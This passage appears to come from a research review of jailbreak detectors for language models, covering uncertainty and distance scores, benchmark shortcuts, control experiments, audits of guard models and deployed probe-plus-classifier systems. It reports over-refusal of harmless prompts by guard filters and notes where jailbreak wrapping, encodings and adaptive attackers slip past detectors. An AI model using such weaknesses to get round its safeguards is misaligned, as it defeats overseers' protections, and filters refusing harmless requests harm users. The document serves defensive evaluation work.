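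Tehabsim and colleagues also examined why MTK scored SAA prompts as suspicious. MTK's ranks show how many harmful reference prompts lie closer to a new prompt than its nearest harmless ones. On three of the four models, SAA prompts had *fewer* of these closer harmful references than harmless prompts did. MTK still ranked the attacks as suspicious because their pattern was abnormal, even though it deviated in the harmless direction. In this case at least, MTK flagged prompts for being unusual rather than for resembling harmful ones.

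Detection also depended heavily on the choice of reference prompts. When the researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful references with prompts in the style of SAA, detection of SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 attacks fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of SAA from 44% to 32% and average detection of the others from 47% to about 10%. The random seed in MTK's released settings gave the best average AUROC of 50 seeds on three models and the second best on the fourth, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

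### Rare prompts and suspicious prompts

The rule for the odds also works for a single prompt:

odds that a prompt is an attack = (attacks ÷ normal prompts) × p(prompt | attack) ÷ p(prompt | normal)

A detector that measures only unfamiliarity estimates the last term, p(prompt | normal), and ignores how often attackers send such a prompt. Some invented figures show how badly this can go:

| Kind of prompt | Share of normal prompts | Share of attacks | Attack share ÷ normal share |
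|---|---|---|---|
| A request to scan medieval Welsh verse | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.1 |
| A role-play scene | 10% | 50% | 5 |

The detector would flag the Welsh verse and pass the role-play, although the role-play is 50 times more likely to be an attack.

Li and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that out-of-distribution detectors are designed to answer the wrong question, and they show that the problem also occurs with text. They tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, which it did with 96% accuracy. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, uncertainty measures also accepted at least 92% of pairs from each of two unfamiliar datasets.

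Distance measures have a different problem. In image experiments, keeping only the directions that best separated a particular foreign dataset from the training data raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But those directions made detection of other foreign datasets worse, so a defender can't choose them in advance.

Better estimates of epistemic uncertainty wouldn't solve this either. With unlimited training data, a Bayesian model would become certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but out-of-distribution inputs would still exist. In one experiment, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added training data.

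An alternative is to train a classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained one to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but failed to do so for hamsters and mice. For jailbreaks, the extra class would need examples that resemble future attacks.

Uncertainty or distance would still be useful, even if neither directly measures whether a prompt is an attack, as long as attacks usually scored high and normal prompts usually scored low. Experiments are needed to test this. Bad results can also come from a faulty benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes its findings as complementary to those of Li and colleagues but identifies a different fault, which is that a benchmark's supposedly out-of-distribution images included a class from the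 training data. Correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

### What do benchmarks compare?

When a test takes its normal prompts from one collection and its attacks from another, a detector can do well by picking up any difference between the collections, such as length, topic or formatting. Fomin, whose probes did much worse on datasets left out of their training, looked for the features responsible. For each feature, he compared its weight in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out one dataset:

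retention = lowest weight with one dataset left out ÷ weight with all datasets

A feature that recognises email formatting might have a weight of 2.0 when the training data includes a set of harmless office emails and 0.2 when that set is removed. Its retention, the second weight divided by the first, would be 0.1, which suggests that it identifies a dataset rather than an attack. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the most important features were such shortcuts. Standard remedies, including adversarial training and reweighting the examples, did not close the performance gap.

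Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured a similar effect in image classifiers. They fitted out-of-distribution detectors using half of a foreign dataset and tested them on the other half, which is the usual check. They then fitted the detectors on other foreign datasets and repeated the test. The table gives AUROC as a percentage:

| Detector | ImageNet, usual check | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, usual check | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
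|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting to foreign images | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Linear classifier on all features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting the detector seemed to improve it greatly but made it worse on a new source. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results this way. This is mildly reassuring about methods such as FJD, which uses attack examples to choose one temperature, although prompts may behave differently from images.

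Detectors trained without attack examples can't learn these shortcuts, but they can still score well because of them. For example, a simple length filter might have scored well in AdaptiveGuard's tests.

#### Three controls

Harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones show whether a detector is just recognising a topic. The intermediate-layer study's score failed such a test on all three models. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, paired each of 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. They used plain requests of both kinds to test six filters:

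| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3, prompted as a judge | 99% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |

The wrongly flagged prompts included a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has developed. Elsewhere in the study, Prompt Guard caught nearly every jailbreak, and Xin and colleagues cite it as one of the effective filters. That result is very weak evidence that it can distinguish attacks from harmless prompts, because a filter that flags every harmless prompt will also catch nearly every attack.

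A second control puts harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrapping as harmful ones. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, used 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, each in a plain and a wrapped version. Their main detector inserts a short learned probe into the system prompt, measures the model's attention to it, and gives a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. The detector is a trained classifier, not an uncertainty measure, but the same control would work for both.

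We calculate from the reported effects that wrapping raised the average score of harmless requests by about 0.03 and lowered that of harmful requests by about 0.22, shrinking the gap between them from 0.65 to 0.39. Without the wrapped harmless requests, we could not tell how much of a change in score came from the wrapping.

Luo and colleagues also tested text encodings. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the detector had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, while a simple measure of how evenly a prompt uses different characters, which uses no language model, reached at least 0.997. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, the detector's AUROC fell to about 0.5. This strengthens the suspicion that RTV's perfect score on Base64 attacks reflects the encoding alone.

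The third control is a set of plain harmful requests, which tests whether a detector responds to harmful content or to the jailbreak technique. If it flags these requests as often as harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak, it may be good at detecting harm, but there is no evidence that it recognises jailbreaking. All three controls together require little more than running the detector on a few hundred extra prompts.

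### Who else gets flagged?

A perplexity filter is likely to flag prompts from programmers and people who write in languages other than English more often than prompts from most users, judging by the false alarms in Alon and Kamfonas's study.

Trained classifiers can also flag specialists' harmless prompts, but they do so because the prompts look like harmful ones, not because they are rare. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that the requests for cyberattack help that Google DeepMind tries to detect closely resemble valuable requests about defending against attacks, and somewhat resemble ordinary coding requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that a probe developed at Anthropic flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the company's separate classifiers did.

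There is less evidence on language. When Luo and colleagues translated both harmless and harmful prompts, their detector's AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.80 in Chinese and 0.78 in French. Clumsy translation probably wasn't the cause, because the AUROC was 0.987 when prompts were translated into another language and back into English. But Chinese and French are among the world's most widely used languages. RTV and AdaptiveGuard were tested on attacks in Zulu, but not on harmless Zulu prompts, so those tests can't show whether the detectors would flag harmless Zulu prompts too.

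### An audit of production classifiers

False alarms are also a problem for the guard models that uncertainty measures would supplement. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) tested five production classifiers: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of paraphrases of harmless prompts.

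The proposed remedy is similar to conformal p-values. Suppose we write nine paraphrases of a harmless prompt. If the wording makes no systematic difference, all ten versions are equally likely to score highest. Flagging the prompt only when it scores higher than all nine paraphrases therefore gives a false positive rate of at most 10% for any classifier.

| | Default thresholds | After calibration |
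|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 5% to 92% | 11% to 23% |
| JailbreakBench prompts caught | 36% to 100% | 10% to 42% |

After calibration, four of the five classifiers caught only 10% to 14% of the JailbreakBench prompts and flagged harmless ones at about the same rate. The fifth, Llama Guard 4, caught 42%. This suggests that much of the apparent detection came from thresholds low enough to flag almost anything that sounded dangerous.

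The audit may be too harsh in two ways. Its 150 harmless prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, which consist largely of safe questions that sound dangerous, so the false positive rates would be much lower on ordinary traffic. Comparing a prompt with its own paraphrases could also penalise a classifier that recognises harm in any wording, because such a classifier should give similar scores to a harmful prompt and an equally harmful paraphrase.

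A guard that accepts one wording of a harmless request and rejects another is a nuisance to users even if its overall false positive rate is low. *When Safety Blocks Sense* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) measures this with a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts, with five rewritten versions of each original. It compares every rejected prompt with the five most similar accepted ones. Some models that refused more often were no more inconsistent, so a refusal rate alone doesn't show how arbitrary the refusals are.

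### Do high scores pick out the attacks that work?

Flagging a real attack prevents harm only if the model would otherwise have answered it. Luo and colleagues tested whether their harmfulness score identified such attacks. Wrapping the 100 harmful requests raised the share that Llama 3.1 8B answered harmfully from 5% to 27%. The wrapped requests also received safer scores from the detector, and its AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803.

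Among the wrapped harmful requests, successful attacks usually scored *lower* than failed ones. The AUROC for picking out the successes was 0.220. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the filter did the following:

| Wrapped harmful requests | Total | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 27 | 4 (15%) | 23 |
| Failed attacks | 73 | 31 (42%) | 42 |

The filter still cut the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23, but most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. Of the attacks it let through, 35% succeeded, compared with 27% of the original set.

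With only 27 successes, these percentages are rough, and they depend on an AI judge's decisions about which answers were harmful. A second judge counted only 14 successes, but the AUROC was still 0.220. Results from seven established attack methods and two other target models were mostly in the same direction, with a pooled AUROC of 0.313. Mistral was an exception, at 0.491, but it answered 68% of the harmful requests even without any wrapping.

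Perplexity was no better than guessing at separating successful jailbreak prompts from failed ones. Its AUROC was 0.487 on 350 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, 133 of which succeeded. Luo and colleagues didn't test output entropy, but it probably falls when an attack completely overcomes refusal. If so, entropy-based detectors such as SENTRY may have a similar weakness.

The model's internal signals contained information about whether an attack succeeded. A classifier trained using these signals to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones reached an AUROC of 0.930, or 0.875 on a type of wrapping it had not seen. But training it required examples of successful jailbreaks, which uncertainty measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

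### What developers deploy

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained to stop jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Cunningham and colleagues ran a newer version on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025.

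The newer system has two stages. A linear probe reads the model's internal activations during every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The two-stage system refused 0.05% of queries. Its first stage flagged 5.5% of queries, which would be too many to refuse, but a flag only triggers a second check. In a million queries, that would be about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. People spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system, and only one attack got it to answer most of the target questions in substantial detail.

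Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining them worked well. But the system averages their scores, as BAGEL does, and doesn't treat disagreement as a warning. Both parts also learned from labelled examples of harmful and harmless conversations, so neither measures how unfamiliar a prompt is.

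OpenAI also uses a first stage that takes little compute, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In one of its systems, the first classifier checks only whether a conversation is about biology, so it flags harmless biology questions by design. The second stage then assesses whether the flagged questions are dangerous.

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini comes closest to using uncertainty. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for their probe:

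| Probe's score | Result |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | Treat the prompt as harmless |
| Between the thresholds | Ask a larger language model |
| At or above the upper threshold | Treat the prompt as an attack |

Passing the probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either model alone. A version of this setup cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The research informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, although the deployed version may not use the same setup.

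A score in the middle range doesn't clearly indicate either of the two labels the probe learned, "harmless" and "attack". An unfamiliar jailbreak may still get a confident "harmless" score, in which case it never reaches the larger model. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.
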